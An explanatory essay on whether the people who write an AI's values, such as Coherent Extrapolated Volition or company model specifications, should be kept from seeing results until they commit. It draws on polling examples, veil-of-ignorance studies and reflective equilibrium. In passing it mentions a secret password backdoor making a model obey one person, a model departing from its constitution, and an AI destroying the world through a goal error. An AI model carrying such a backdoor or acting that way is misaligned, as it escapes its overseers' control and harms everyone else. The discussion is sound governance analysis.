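# Keeping the designers of an AI's values from seeing the results until they commit

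## What would be hidden, from whom, and until when

Anyone who builds an advanced AI system has to decide what it should value, or at least how it should work that out. In practice, designers write something down, train a model on it, look at how the model behaves and revise what they wrote. Researchers in some other fields distrust this process when the person revising the method also cares what the answer is. In clinical trials and particle physics, they often hide the answer until they have settled the method. The designers of an AI's values could take the same precaution, but while the results were hidden, they couldn't see whether those results were disastrous.

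In an invented example of the worry, a team wants an AI to act on what people in general wish for. It polls 1,000 people, who score several hundred proposals from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly for), and writes a rule that the AI shall adopt any proposal with an average score above 2. When the team runs the rule, one of the proposals it selects is a compulsory weekly day of rest, with all shops shut. The 300 devout respondents gave it 9 and the other 700 gave it −0.5, for an average of 2.35. Nobody on the team wants this. One member rereads the rule and spots a flaw: a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a majority with mild ones. The team limits scores to between −5 and +5, which lowers the average to 1.15, so the rule no longer selects the day of rest.

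The flaw is real, and plenty of people would cap the scores for reasons unrelated to shop hours. But suppose the poll also reached too few people in the countryside, so it counted the devout as 30 percent of the population when they are really 46 percent. With that corrected, the day of rest passes even under the cap, at 2.03. The team never finds this out, because it stopped looking for flaws once the answer looked right. No one lied, and the team could defend the one change it made, but the result still moved toward what the team already preferred.

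### Coherent extrapolated volition

The team's rule is a *value specification*, meaning the text, rules, data or training targets that people use to try to set an AI's values. The *value designers* are the people who write or choose the specification, along with any AI assistants that help them. The team's rule just adds up what people say they want. An *extrapolation procedure* instead computes what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and the AI is meant to follow the result.

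The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). The AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished we were, wherever those improved wishes agree. To illustrate "knew more", Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for B, so under CEV, B counts as what he wants. "Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and better. For example, with another week to consider, a person might drop an elaborate plan for a simple one.

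Coherence is how Yudkowsky would turn billions of extrapolated wishes into something an AI can act on. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. Where people's extrapolated wishes differ widely, the AI should leave the matter open.

The programmers' version is only a starting point, which he calls an "initial dynamic". Once it works well enough, the AI uses it to find out what procedure humanity would prefer, which may mean rewriting the original, replacing it entirely or shutting it down. This was meant to spare the programmers from having to get everything right the first time.

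The programmers' choices may still affect the outcome. Yudkowsky granted that they choose where the process of rewriting begins, and he did not know whether different starting points would lead to different end points or all converge. Someone must also choose many settings, such as how far to extrapolate a person before the result stops counting as that person's wish, and how much agreement is enough. He called his own measures for such things ad hoc, and he expected programmers to tinker with the initial version for years. If they can see what it recommends while they tinker, each adjustment could repeat what happened to the day of rest.

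CEV remains a proposal, and its supporters do not recommend it for a first attempt. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that a project's members might agree on it for their second advanced AI, after a first one with a much narrower job.

### How laboratories write and revise values now

Current AI companies write long documents in ordinary English about how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

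OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the text to be zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so the drafters already know how the models behave when they start. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the new constitution it published in January 2026.

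The text then shapes training, much of which is carried out by AI systems. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material for later versions, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, told an audience at Yale Law School that a word like "ethical" in the document in some sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean while generating that material. He also described the constitution as a tool for experiment: "if I word the constitution like this, see what happens." This is a sensible way to engineer a model, but it isn't at all blind, because the people choosing the wording can see its results and revise it.

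Human judgement about what compliance looks like shapes the tests as well as the models being tested. For an automated check of whether its models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI had at least one researcher review every test prompt. People also labelled invented responses as compliant or not, and the company compared those labels with the results from its scoring rubrics.

The last step, revision, matters most here. When training has taught a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". Changing the Spec can be legitimate, since the rule is sometimes the mistake. But the designers choose which to change after they have seen how the model behaves.

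Revisions are frequent. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update that drew on the company's experience applying the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another update on August 18, 2026, which, among other changes, clarified how a model should handle false premises and dropped guidance for older models. Both companies call their text a living document.

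One project came quite close to the invented poll. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right response (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants ranked four candidate responses per prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec as written, and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

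OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the first, a model drafted changes, tested them and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read the preferences and wrote proposals, which a model checked against the participants' written reasons. Staff reviewed both sets of proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and setting others aside "based on principle or feasibility".

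OpenAI had good reasons for caution. Participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, for example ranking responses about erotica without having to think about children's safety, and the study could not detect risks such as mass political persuasion. Still, the reviewers knew what the public had asked for when they decided which requests to accept. It is unclear from the published account whether they would have found the same objections to a proposal they liked. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

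### Three routes for a designer's preferences

A designer's own preferences can get into a specification in ways that call for different remedies, and it is easy to run them together.

*Built-in values* are there before any result exists. The polling team made moral choices when it decided to ask living people, give each an equal say and set the bar at 2, whether or not anyone thought of them that way. CEV, as Arbital's article describes it, would extrapolate all humans now alive, leaving out other mammals and the dead. A reader's comment below the article lists rival schemes, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. Hiding results does not remove such choices, and it does not stop designers from guessing the results. Someone who cares a great deal about animals could suspect, without computing anything, that giving animals a share of the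 vote would change the outcome.

A separate and fair complaint is about who gets to make these choices. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that no democratic process produces AI constitutions and no independent body settles disputes over what they mean. Even if a small team were perfectly blinded, the same few people would still be making the choices.

In *unconscious steering*, the designers unintentionally make choices that push the result toward what they prefer or expect. This is what happened with the day of rest. The designers would have chosen differently had the result been different, but they would sincerely deny that the result was their reason. Blinding mainly addresses this problem, because people who don't know what the answers are can't selectively look for flaws in the ones they dislike.

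*Deliberate steering* means knowingly changing a specification to get a preferred result. Blinding makes this harder, because someone attempting it can no longer check whether a change had the desired effect. But they could still look at the results secretly or write the preference in from the start. Carlsmith raises the possibility of a secret password that makes a model obey one individual whatever its constitution permits, and thinks that ruling this out would take fairly comprehensive oversight of the whole company. Withholding results from honest designers would not replace that oversight.

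AI companies' descriptions of their own procedures don't establish how much steering of either kind goes on there.

### Blinding, commitment and unblinding

*Blinding* means withholding or disguising a result from those whose choices could affect it. Here, the result is what a specification or extrapolation procedure implies or produces when someone runs it. Designers can still read and argue over every line of the procedure. Disguising the result can be enough. For example, the polling team might learn that 12 proposals passed, but see a number in place of each proposal's name. The team could then confirm that the rule works at all without finding out which proposals it favours.

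*Commitment* is the point after which the designers may no longer change the specification in response to its result. *Unblinding* is the release of the hidden result, once the designers have met conditions they fixed in advance. In the polling case, a *custodian*, someone outside the team, would hold the scores. The team would argue about caps and rural sampling without knowing which proposals would gain, and would hand over a final rule before the custodian revealed any scores. The team might well adopt the cap, but it would do so because it thought the cap was right.

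Blinding and commitment only work together. If a team has already seen the day of rest, committing to the capped rule doesn't undo that result's influence on its choice. Working blind doesn't help either if the team can revise everything after seeing the results, because it can then start steering toward the ones it prefers.

Commitment fits poorly with current practice, because OpenAI lists the ability to revise the Model Spec as one of its three criteria of success. OpenAI could sensibly commit to a single version, or to a single decision such as which public proposals to accept, until the next round of revisions. With CEV, the designers may have no chance to revise the result once a very powerful AI begins to act on it.

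It also matters who the information is hidden from. Companies already hide much from the public. Carlsmith notes that the training data and some of the training techniques behind Claude are not public, though they help determine how it behaves. That secrecy doesn't prevent steering, because the designers can still see everything, and it makes outside criticism harder.

Blinding here means hiding the result from the designers while letting a custodian see it. Publishing the result would defeat the purpose, because the designers could see it. AI assistants that draft or grade need to be blinded too, because their suggestions could otherwise leak the result.

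A stricter arrangement would hide the result from everyone until the AI acts on it. Besides preventing steering, this would make it easier for people to agree on the procedure. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree to let an AI work it out from sound rules of inference. According to Arbital, they will agree more easily if the AI has not yet produced an answer or does not disclose it. But if the procedure has gone badly wrong, nobody finds out before the AI acts.

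People who weigh these dangers differently reach one of three views. The first is that designers should not see the results until they commit, because people who can see the answer will be tempted to override it, which would defeat the purpose of asking. The second is that designers should look freely, because seeing what a procedure produces is the best way to discover that it is broken. The third is a compromise that allows limited looking, for instance by letting one person see the result and say only yes or no.

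## The case for keeping designers blind

The first argument for keeping designers blind is that the rare technical skill needed to build an advanced AI doesn't entitle them to a bigger say in humanity's future. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

A team that can look at the result and try again has more influence than anyone else, even if its procedure counts everyone equally. Under CEV, each programmer's extrapolated wishes would be one set among billions. But if the team can see what those billions would want and rewrite the procedure when it dislikes the answer, it has a veto that nobody else has.

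Yudkowsky's test for advice about what a superintelligence should do was to delete the adviser's name before reading it. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, though other people might want to own it too. Without the name, "Give the world to me" becomes "give the world to somebody", which doesn't help Dennis. The only advice still worth giving is a general policy that the adviser would accept without knowing whose name will fill the gap.

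### Programmers with terrible values

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would botch it, as most people would, and the AI would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined a much more capable group of terrorists who could solve the technical problems, knew some history and were afraid of making a mistake. They still wanted to destroy Israel and the United States and subordinate women to men, and they thought of themselves as good people.

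One of them asks the others to imagine that an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence. What could they tell him to stop him from ruining the future of Islam? A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but another points out that he would never listen. They need advice that he would accept and that would also save him from errors he doesn't know he is making. They could best persuade him by showing that he would want them to follow the same advice.

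Yudkowsky, an atheist, tries to work out what Muslims would advise him to do. They would tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more and thought better. They would want him to include the whole world, because he would never agree to include only Muslims. Since most of the world isn't Muslim, they might also ask him to extrapolate quite far, expecting that everyone would eventually accept Islam as true. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, but he and they can accept the same procedure while making opposite predictions about where it leads.

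If the terrorists ran the procedure and saw that humanity ends up atheist, they would take this as strong evidence of a bug and try to fix it. Yudkowsky did not want them to see the result. If the design required someone to check it, he would advise the terrorists to add safeguards to the check, so that they would keep expecting Islam to triumph "and not be tempted to meddle".

It is easier to agree that these terrorists shouldn't see the results before committing than to accept the same rule for oneself. But the terrorists are as sure of their values as anyone else, so a designer's confidence can't show that the designer can safely look.

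Yudkowsky thought that peeking at the result and trusting a result no one had seen were both serious matters for programmers. He did not rule out peeking, and he hoped that a better theory of AI would settle how much checking was necessary.

### What happens to a procedure that its designers can override

Arbital's article on CEV returns to this problem under the heading "Moral hazard vs. debugging". Moral hazard here means programmers' temptation to take control of the future. In economics, the term refers to the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear the consequences.

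The article's example is a group of ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. If they programmed in their own values directly, they would ask for glorious deaths in combat. Suppose they are wise enough to write a CEV procedure instead, but they peek at the result before putting it into effect. They are horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in combat, and they override it. (Arbital also imagines Greeks who virtuously refuse to look, and whose world a bug then turns into paperclips.)

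Overriding the result defeats the purpose of the procedure. On any question where the Greeks have a firm view, they accept a result that matches it and override one that doesn't, so they do what they would have done without the procedure. However, they can now claim that all of humanity stands behind their choice.

The procedure could still decide questions on which the Greeks have no firm view, and it might occasionally change their minds. But the most dangerous moral errors are often ones that people hold confidently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that medieval Europeans considered it respectable entertainment to watch a political prisoner being tortured to death, and that sixteenth-century Parisians enjoyed burning cats. He thinks people today are very likely making grave moral mistakes too. A procedure like CEV is supposed to catch such mistakes,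 but it can't if the people making them can overrule it.

Yudkowsky objects even to letting designers override only a truly horrifying result. He considers it guaranteed that something about a good future would horrify people now, because moral progress would carry that future away from present attitudes. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Many would be appalled that federal law had imposed racial equality on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this.

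If so, horror is poor evidence that a procedure is broken. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its procedure has a serious flaw. Suppose also that a flawed procedure would always produce something horrifying, and a sound one would do so 90 percent of the time. If the team looks and is horrified, it should raise its estimate to only about 11 percent. A team in shock would probably raise it by more. But looking would be very informative if it revealed a result that a sound procedure would almost never produce, such as the death of everyone on Earth. This is the greatest weakness in the case for strict blindness.

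### Agreeing before anyone knows who has won

Blindness might also help rivals accept a common procedure. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over how the AI starts out. He used the example of random seeds, the arbitrary numbers from which some programs begin. One seed might lead to a future in which you rule Australia, but nobody knows which one, so there's no point in fighting over the choice.

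He thought something similar might be true of two careful AI projects with different values. They probably wouldn't know whether they had anything to fight over, and "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care".

In Bostrom's example, a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association would both be unhappy with a compromise that let girls go to school only until ninth grade. But both might accept CEV, because each believes that people would agree with him if they knew more and had fewer prejudices.

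Both sides can have reason to accept a procedure before they see its result, even if one of them would reject it afterwards. Suppose each side values getting its preferred future at 1 and the other side's at 0. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight leaves each of them 0.2 worse off, so fighting is worth 0.3. If each side thinks the procedure is equally likely to favour either of them, accepting it is worth 0.5, and both accept. If each is confident of being proved right, accepting looks better still. But if they see the result before they commit, the losing side can accept 0 or fight for an expected 0.3, so it has a reason to fight.

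Hiding the results also makes it harder to recruit bystanders. In an example from Arbital's article, Alice tries to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's. Before anyone has computed the results, she has little to offer them, since she would have to show that her extrapolated wishes are more likely than Bob's to match theirs. The obvious compromise is to include everyone. Once the results are out, Alice could form an alliance with everyone who does better under her wishes than under the compromise.

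The agreement argument only works if the result is hard to guess. If the member of the Taliban privately puts his chances at one in five, accepting is worth 0.2 to him and he will refuse from the start. The argument also doesn't justify hiding the result forever. The loser will find out by the time the AI acts, so the parties need a way to hold each other to the deal. Arbital suggests setting up commitments and checks before anyone knows the result. If those bind the parties, revealing the result can't undo the agreement.

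### Sponsors who see the price

The people paying for an AI could have second thoughts as well. Bostrom considers a plan in which a separate AI, built only to answer questions, forecasts what an AI following CEV would do. The forecast could include pictures of the future, statistics about how well people live and biographies of typical inhabitants. If it showed a ruined world, the project could scrap its design and start again.

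But a forecast could also weaken the sponsor's willingness to defer. Bostrom raises this worry on behalf of people who would rather have the AI do what is morally right than what humanity would wish. They might fear that the sponsor would lose its resolve once it saw every sacrifice morality required. For example, a rich government might endorse fairness to all humanity and then learn that this would cost it most of its wealth.

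He has a similar concern about everyone else. People might be better off with a future that contains some surprises and leaves room to grow. If they could inspect every detail and keep asking for changes, they would probably end up with one closely fitted to their present tastes.

Bostrom still favoured a preview, with tight limits on what the reviewer could do in response, since a sponsor having second thoughts is a small problem compared with an AI that destroys the world.

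### Veils of ignorance

Philosophers have long used ignorance to make choices fairer. John Rawls, the best known of them, asked what principles people would choose for their society if a "veil of ignorance" kept them from knowing their own place in it. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have no selfish reason to favour either group.

The veil removes self-interest from the designers' choice, but it doesn't determine what they should choose. Suppose four people have harvests of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and an AI can either add 10 to the smallest or 30 to the largest. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, so they would help the person with 10. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the total, so they would help the person with 40.

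Laws can make politicians less sure how their decisions will affect them personally. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule wrote about such rules in a 2001 article, *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*. The US Constitution, for instance, delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so members voting on a raise can't be sure they will still be there to collect it.

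Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil on choices about AI. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees for a small cash bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, though participants in most of the studies thought they were people. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group: collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the dense fields. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

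After the harvest, the researchers assigned each person a random new field and asked which principle they would choose now. They were most interested in people whose earlier choice would now cost them money.

The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means the veil made no difference. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 percent of those behind the veil did.

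| Study | People recruited | Version | Choosing to help the worst-off | Keeping a choice that now costs money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, with a larger sample | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

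The smaller studies gave imprecise estimates. In the first, the true odds ratio for helping the worst-off could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies are a better guide and show a moderate effect.

In the second study, 66 percent of those who chose from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that choice even when it left them worse off, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the biggest total harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 percent, so the veil did not make people more loyal to whatever they had chosen. Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by getting people to reason about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted the choice far better than their attitude to risk or their politics did. But they gave these explanations after choosing, so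 some may have been justifications rather than causes.

These experiments support blinding an AI's designers only indirectly, because they did not test whether people write a fairer procedure when they can't see its results. Participants could see how each principle would affect every field, but some did not know which field was theirs. Blinded designers would know who they are and what they believe, but not what their procedure produces. Both kinds of ignorance make it harder for people to pick an option because it suits them. However, the participants had at most a few pounds at stake, whereas the terrorists and the Greeks would meddle out of conviction.

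The fifth study suggests that disguising results by replacing names with numbers or letters may weaken the veil's effect. Participants saw charts of who would get what, but no verbal descriptions, and the veil had no clear effect on their choices. The sample was small, so the study may have missed a real effect. People behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others did when explaining their choices, so thinking about fairness may not be enough to change what people choose.

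### Whether a programmer is really behind a veil

A critic could object that the comparison with Rawls fails. The people behind his veil don't know their religion, talents or temperament, but a programmer knows hers and would only be pretending not to. She may well wish that al-Qaeda's programmers would use a neutral procedure, because she thinks their values are terrible and hers are better. On this view, it doesn't follow that she should use one herself, and her doing so won't make them do the same.

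The best reply is that the programmer's ignorance is more real than the kind Rawls imagined. She doesn't know which of her moral beliefs would survive if she knew more and thought for longer, whereas nobody can forget their own religion in order to design a society. She can't use the beliefs in doubt to rule out being as badly wrong as the terrorists are, so she wants a procedure that would rescue her if she were, whether or not they would do the same for her.

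A programmer who has seen where her procedure leads can't go back to not knowing, whereas a reader of Rawls can repeat his thought experiment at any time because the ignorance is only imagined. The critic is still right that the programmer knows her present values, and blinding can't stop her from building them in.

### When it is better not to know

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses deliberate ignorance, the choice not to seek available information. After German reunification, people could read the files that East Germany's security service had kept on them. More than two million applied, but probably most of those with files did not. Some, including the novelist Günter Grass, didn't want to learn which of their acquaintances had informed on them. They knew they would hold it against the informers, perhaps unfairly, since they couldn't tell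 whether those people had acted out of belief, for money or under threat.

Grass had reason to expect that the information would affect his judgement more than it should, and that he couldn't just choose to ignore it. Some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen for the same reason, and according to Hertwig and colleagues, this has increased the share of women they hire. Judges learn nothing useful about how a musician plays from her appearance, so they lose nothing by not seeing her.

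Not knowing can also do great harm. Hertwig and colleagues point to child abuse in sports and schools, where people in authority seem to have wilfully ignored troubling information. The information they avoided was what they needed in order to act.

Blinding can also fail when the hidden information leaks through something else. A widely used medical algorithm had no access to patients' race, but it used past spending on their health care to measure how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. AI designers who can't see a result might infer it from test cases, or from the mood of a colleague who has seen it.

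Hertwig and colleagues also describe a rule that depends on timing. American courts generally may not use a defendant's criminal record to show guilt, because it could prejudice the verdict. After a conviction, however, the record is crucial in deciding the sentence.

Designers also make different kinds of decisions, and some are easier to make blind than others. The polling team that disliked the compulsory day of rest could decide how many people to survey in the countryside without knowing which proposals would pass. It would be much harder for the pollsters to tell whether the rule was selecting proposals that nobody wanted if they couldn't look at any of the proposals.

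## The case for letting designers see the results

In Arbital's other story, the Greeks do everything an advocate of blindness would ask and refuse to look at the output. But a superintelligence runs their CEV procedure in a way they hadn't foreseen, and their world turns into paperclips. (Paperclips are a stock example in AI safety writing of something worthless that a powerful AI might make in vast numbers because of a mistake in its goal.) If the Greeks had looked at the output, they would have seen that something was badly wrong.

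Rereading what they had written might not have revealed the mistake, because a description can sound right when the thing it describes is wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone could call a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of his leaves. He also thought that an AI trained to make people smile, which sounds harmless, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

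Existing models can depart from their written instructions too. When Anthropic published its new constitution, it warned that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

Yudkowsky's general safety rule was not to trust anything, including a moral principle, until you see that it works better than you do. He added that parts you can trust separately may fail when you put them together. Designers who commit blind have to trust the whole system before they see what it produces.

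### A ruined world against a greedy sponsor

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought his worry about sponsors was far out of proportion to the danger of not looking at the results. She argued that nobody who saw a substantial chance of an AI destroying the world would give up an effective check because the sponsors might then demand a larger share of the benefits.

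Her comparison is convincing when the temptation is greed. Suppose a good future scores 100 and paperclips score 0. The procedure has a 10 percent chance of ending in paperclips, and looking would let the team catch and fix eight out of ten such failures. Looking then raises the expected score by 8 points. It is still worth doing even if it also leads the sponsors to grab something that leaves everyone else 5 points worse off.

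But the Greeks who peeked replaced the result with their own values, which is worse than taking a bigger slice. Suppose designers who see a sound result override it a quarter of the time, and each override makes the future 40 points worse. Looking then loses 9 points on average (90 percent × 25 percent × 40), slightly more than it saves. These numbers are all invented, but they show that whether designers should look depends on how often they would override a sound result and how much worse their replacement would be, as well as on how terrible paperclips would be.

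Grace suggested that deliberate randomness could replace some of the ignorance that a preview removes. For example, ten countries might fund an AI and see a preview in which some countries end up richer than others. A lottery would then decide which country gets which place. The sponsors could still reject a ruined world, but none could reject the plan on the grounds that it would be worse off than the others. A lottery addresses objections based on self-interest but not those based on conviction, so it wouldn't have reassured the Greeks who peeked.

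She also doubted that people could review an AI's plans well enough to find subtle errors. If human values are so intricate that designers have failed to get them into an AI, the AI probably can't identify the parts of its plan that people would dislike. Review would help only within a fairly narrow range of ability, where the AI lacks some details of what people value but can still identify where those details matter. A team of programmers might manage to oversee one AI for a short time, but she didn't think people could keep overseeing trillions of AI agents, each smarter and faster than a human.

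Yudkowsky's criticism of short lists of moral principles suggests what a reviewer might miss. He thought human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that served only ten would ignore the rest. It might keep people from harm but take away their liberty. A preview of that future could show healthy people in comfortable homes, and a reviewer might not notice that none of them had chosen where to live.

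A preview is therefore much better at catching a future full of paperclips than at catching a slightly wrong account of what people want. It is also risky because, as Arbital warns, a simulated future could contain material that directly hijacks the viewer's mind.

### Testing principles against cases

Seeing results can also show designers that a principle they believed in is wrong. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of reasoning. They change a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't give up. Rawls applied this idea to ethics in 1971 and named it *reflective equilibrium*. People who use the method adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method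 in moral and political philosophy.

Suppose a designer thinks an AI should always do whatever produces the most total happiness. Philosophers test this principle with the case of a sheriff whose town is about to riot over a murder. He can't find the murderer, but he can prevent the riot and save several lives by hanging an innocent man everyone thinks is guilty. The principle implies he should. Most people decide that the principle needs changing, and they have good reason to. They found it attractive because it gave sensible answers in ordinary cases, and they are far surer that the sheriff shouldn't hang an innocent man than they ever were of the principle.

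Yudkowsky similarly found a problem with a rival to CEV by asking what it would do. Under this scheme, the AI would give each individual his or her own extrapolated wish. He noticed that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that took the baby's psychology literally might turn the baby into some kind of super-infant that never became a recognisable person. He compared this to "following philosophy off a cliff". He also had other objections to the scheme, and he granted that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

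People's approval of a principle in the abstract may not mean much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on an old finding from survey research that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.) People's support could also depend on whether a principle is worded as "AI should be honest" or "AI should not deceive users". The paper suggests forcing people to make trade-offs, to test whether their general answers predict their judgements about concrete cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise recommends that people who deliberate about an AI's principles also work out how to apply them in specific situations, including when the principles conflict.

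A blinded team could do much of this by inventing a thousand cases like the sheriff's and checking its specification against them, without seeing what the specification implies for the real world. Physicists who hide their results from themselves rely on tests of this kind. But the team would miss the cases nobody thought to invent, and a superintelligence might produce many of those.

Rawls also wanted people to start only from *considered judgements*, the ones they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. A rich government that has just learned what fairness will cost it fails the last condition. A team in shock at its own results isn't in a good state to judge them either, though it might be after a month. So Rawls's method supports letting somebody see the results, but that person may not be the designer,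 and their first reaction may not be the one to use.

The polling team that capped its scores after seeing the compulsory day of rest could claim to have been using reflective equilibrium, since it changed a rule to fit its judgement about a case. But the philosopher Catherine Elgin warned that beliefs may support one another only because of "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations", and the team had stopped looking before it found the error in its rural sample. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, wanted the theories behind a principle to have some support besides the judgements the principle was meant to fit. The polling team could apply a similar test by checking whether the cap gave better answers on proposals unrelated to shop hours.

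### How much horror counts as evidence

Yudkowsky's American of 1800, shown the year 2000, could reason the way people do about the sheriff and get the wrong answer. If he were more certain that interracial marriage was wrong than that slavery was wrong, he would give up abolition. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He found the characters in 1950s films stranger than most of the aliens in contemporary films, and he expected a much larger gap between people now and those living after superintelligence, who might, for instance, have abandoned private property.

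The same visitor would also have been rightly horrified by the twentieth century's death camps. He would react with horror to both real catastrophes and moral progress, and he would have trouble telling them apart.

Some philosophers think we have specific reasons to distrust such reactions. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values by favoring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

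Peter Singer applied this to a pair of cases. In one, you can switch a runaway trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People tend to find pushing much worse. Singer explained this by pointing out that our ancestors could kill someone at close quarters a million years ago, whereas switching a trolley has only been possible for a century or two. He thought that difference had no moral importance, so philosophers shouldn't give such reactions a central role. Philosophical training may not make these reactions more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2015 study in which professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and wording of the cases, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

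Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can take all this into account and discount the judgements they have reason to distrust. Singer complained that a method that can accommodate every objection is close to empty. His complaint is fair if the method is supposed to settle philosophical arguments. But the reply is useful to designers, because they can discount their disgust at an unfamiliar way of life and still take seriously a result in which everyone is in pain.

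A more sweeping version of the debunking argument wouldn't favour blinding the designers. Dale and Saad point out that if evolution has discredited all our moral judgements, it has also discredited our judgement about which standard an AI should use to find better ones. A blinded team that decides to count everyone's wishes equally relies on moral judgement as much as a team that sees the results.

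How much a team should learn from being horrified by its results depends mainly on how often a sound procedure would horrify it. Suppose 1,000 teams each build a procedure, and 100 of the procedures are defective. If defective procedures horrify their teams 90 percent of the time and sound ones do so 20 percent of the time, then 90 teams with defective procedures and 180 teams with sound ones will be horrified. So 90 of the 270 horrified teams, or 33 percent, have a defective procedure, compared with 10 percent of all teams. If sound procedures horrified teams as often as defective ones, the share among horrified teams would also be 10 percent.

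| How often a sound procedure horrifies | Chance of a defect if the team is horrified | Chance of a defect if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

When sound procedures rarely produce horrifying results, a team is right to look harder for bugs in a result it hates than in one it likes. Some of the polling team's apparent bias may therefore have been a sensible use of evidence. But in the 20 percent case, two out of three horrified teams would have a sound procedure. A horrified team would then have good reason to look for a bug, but if it couldn't find one, its horror would be a poor reason to override the result.

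Nobody can count how often sound procedures horrify people, because nobody has a collection of procedures known to be sound. But the frequency depends partly on how far the designers choose to extrapolate people's wishes. Yudkowsky called an extrapolated wish short-distance if you would readily agree with it once you heard it explained, and medium-distance if you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. A sound procedure that stays at a short distance should rarely horrify anyone who hears the explanation, but one that goes further could horrify people often. Horror is therefore better evidence about a rule for a present-day chatbot than about CEV.

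Researchers could make a rough estimate from history by listing moral changes that nearly everyone now accepts, such as votes for women, and working out how many people at the time found the prospect horrifying. The weakness of this method is that people today would decide which changes counted as progress. A team could also run its procedure on only the opinions of 1800 and see whether it produces the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

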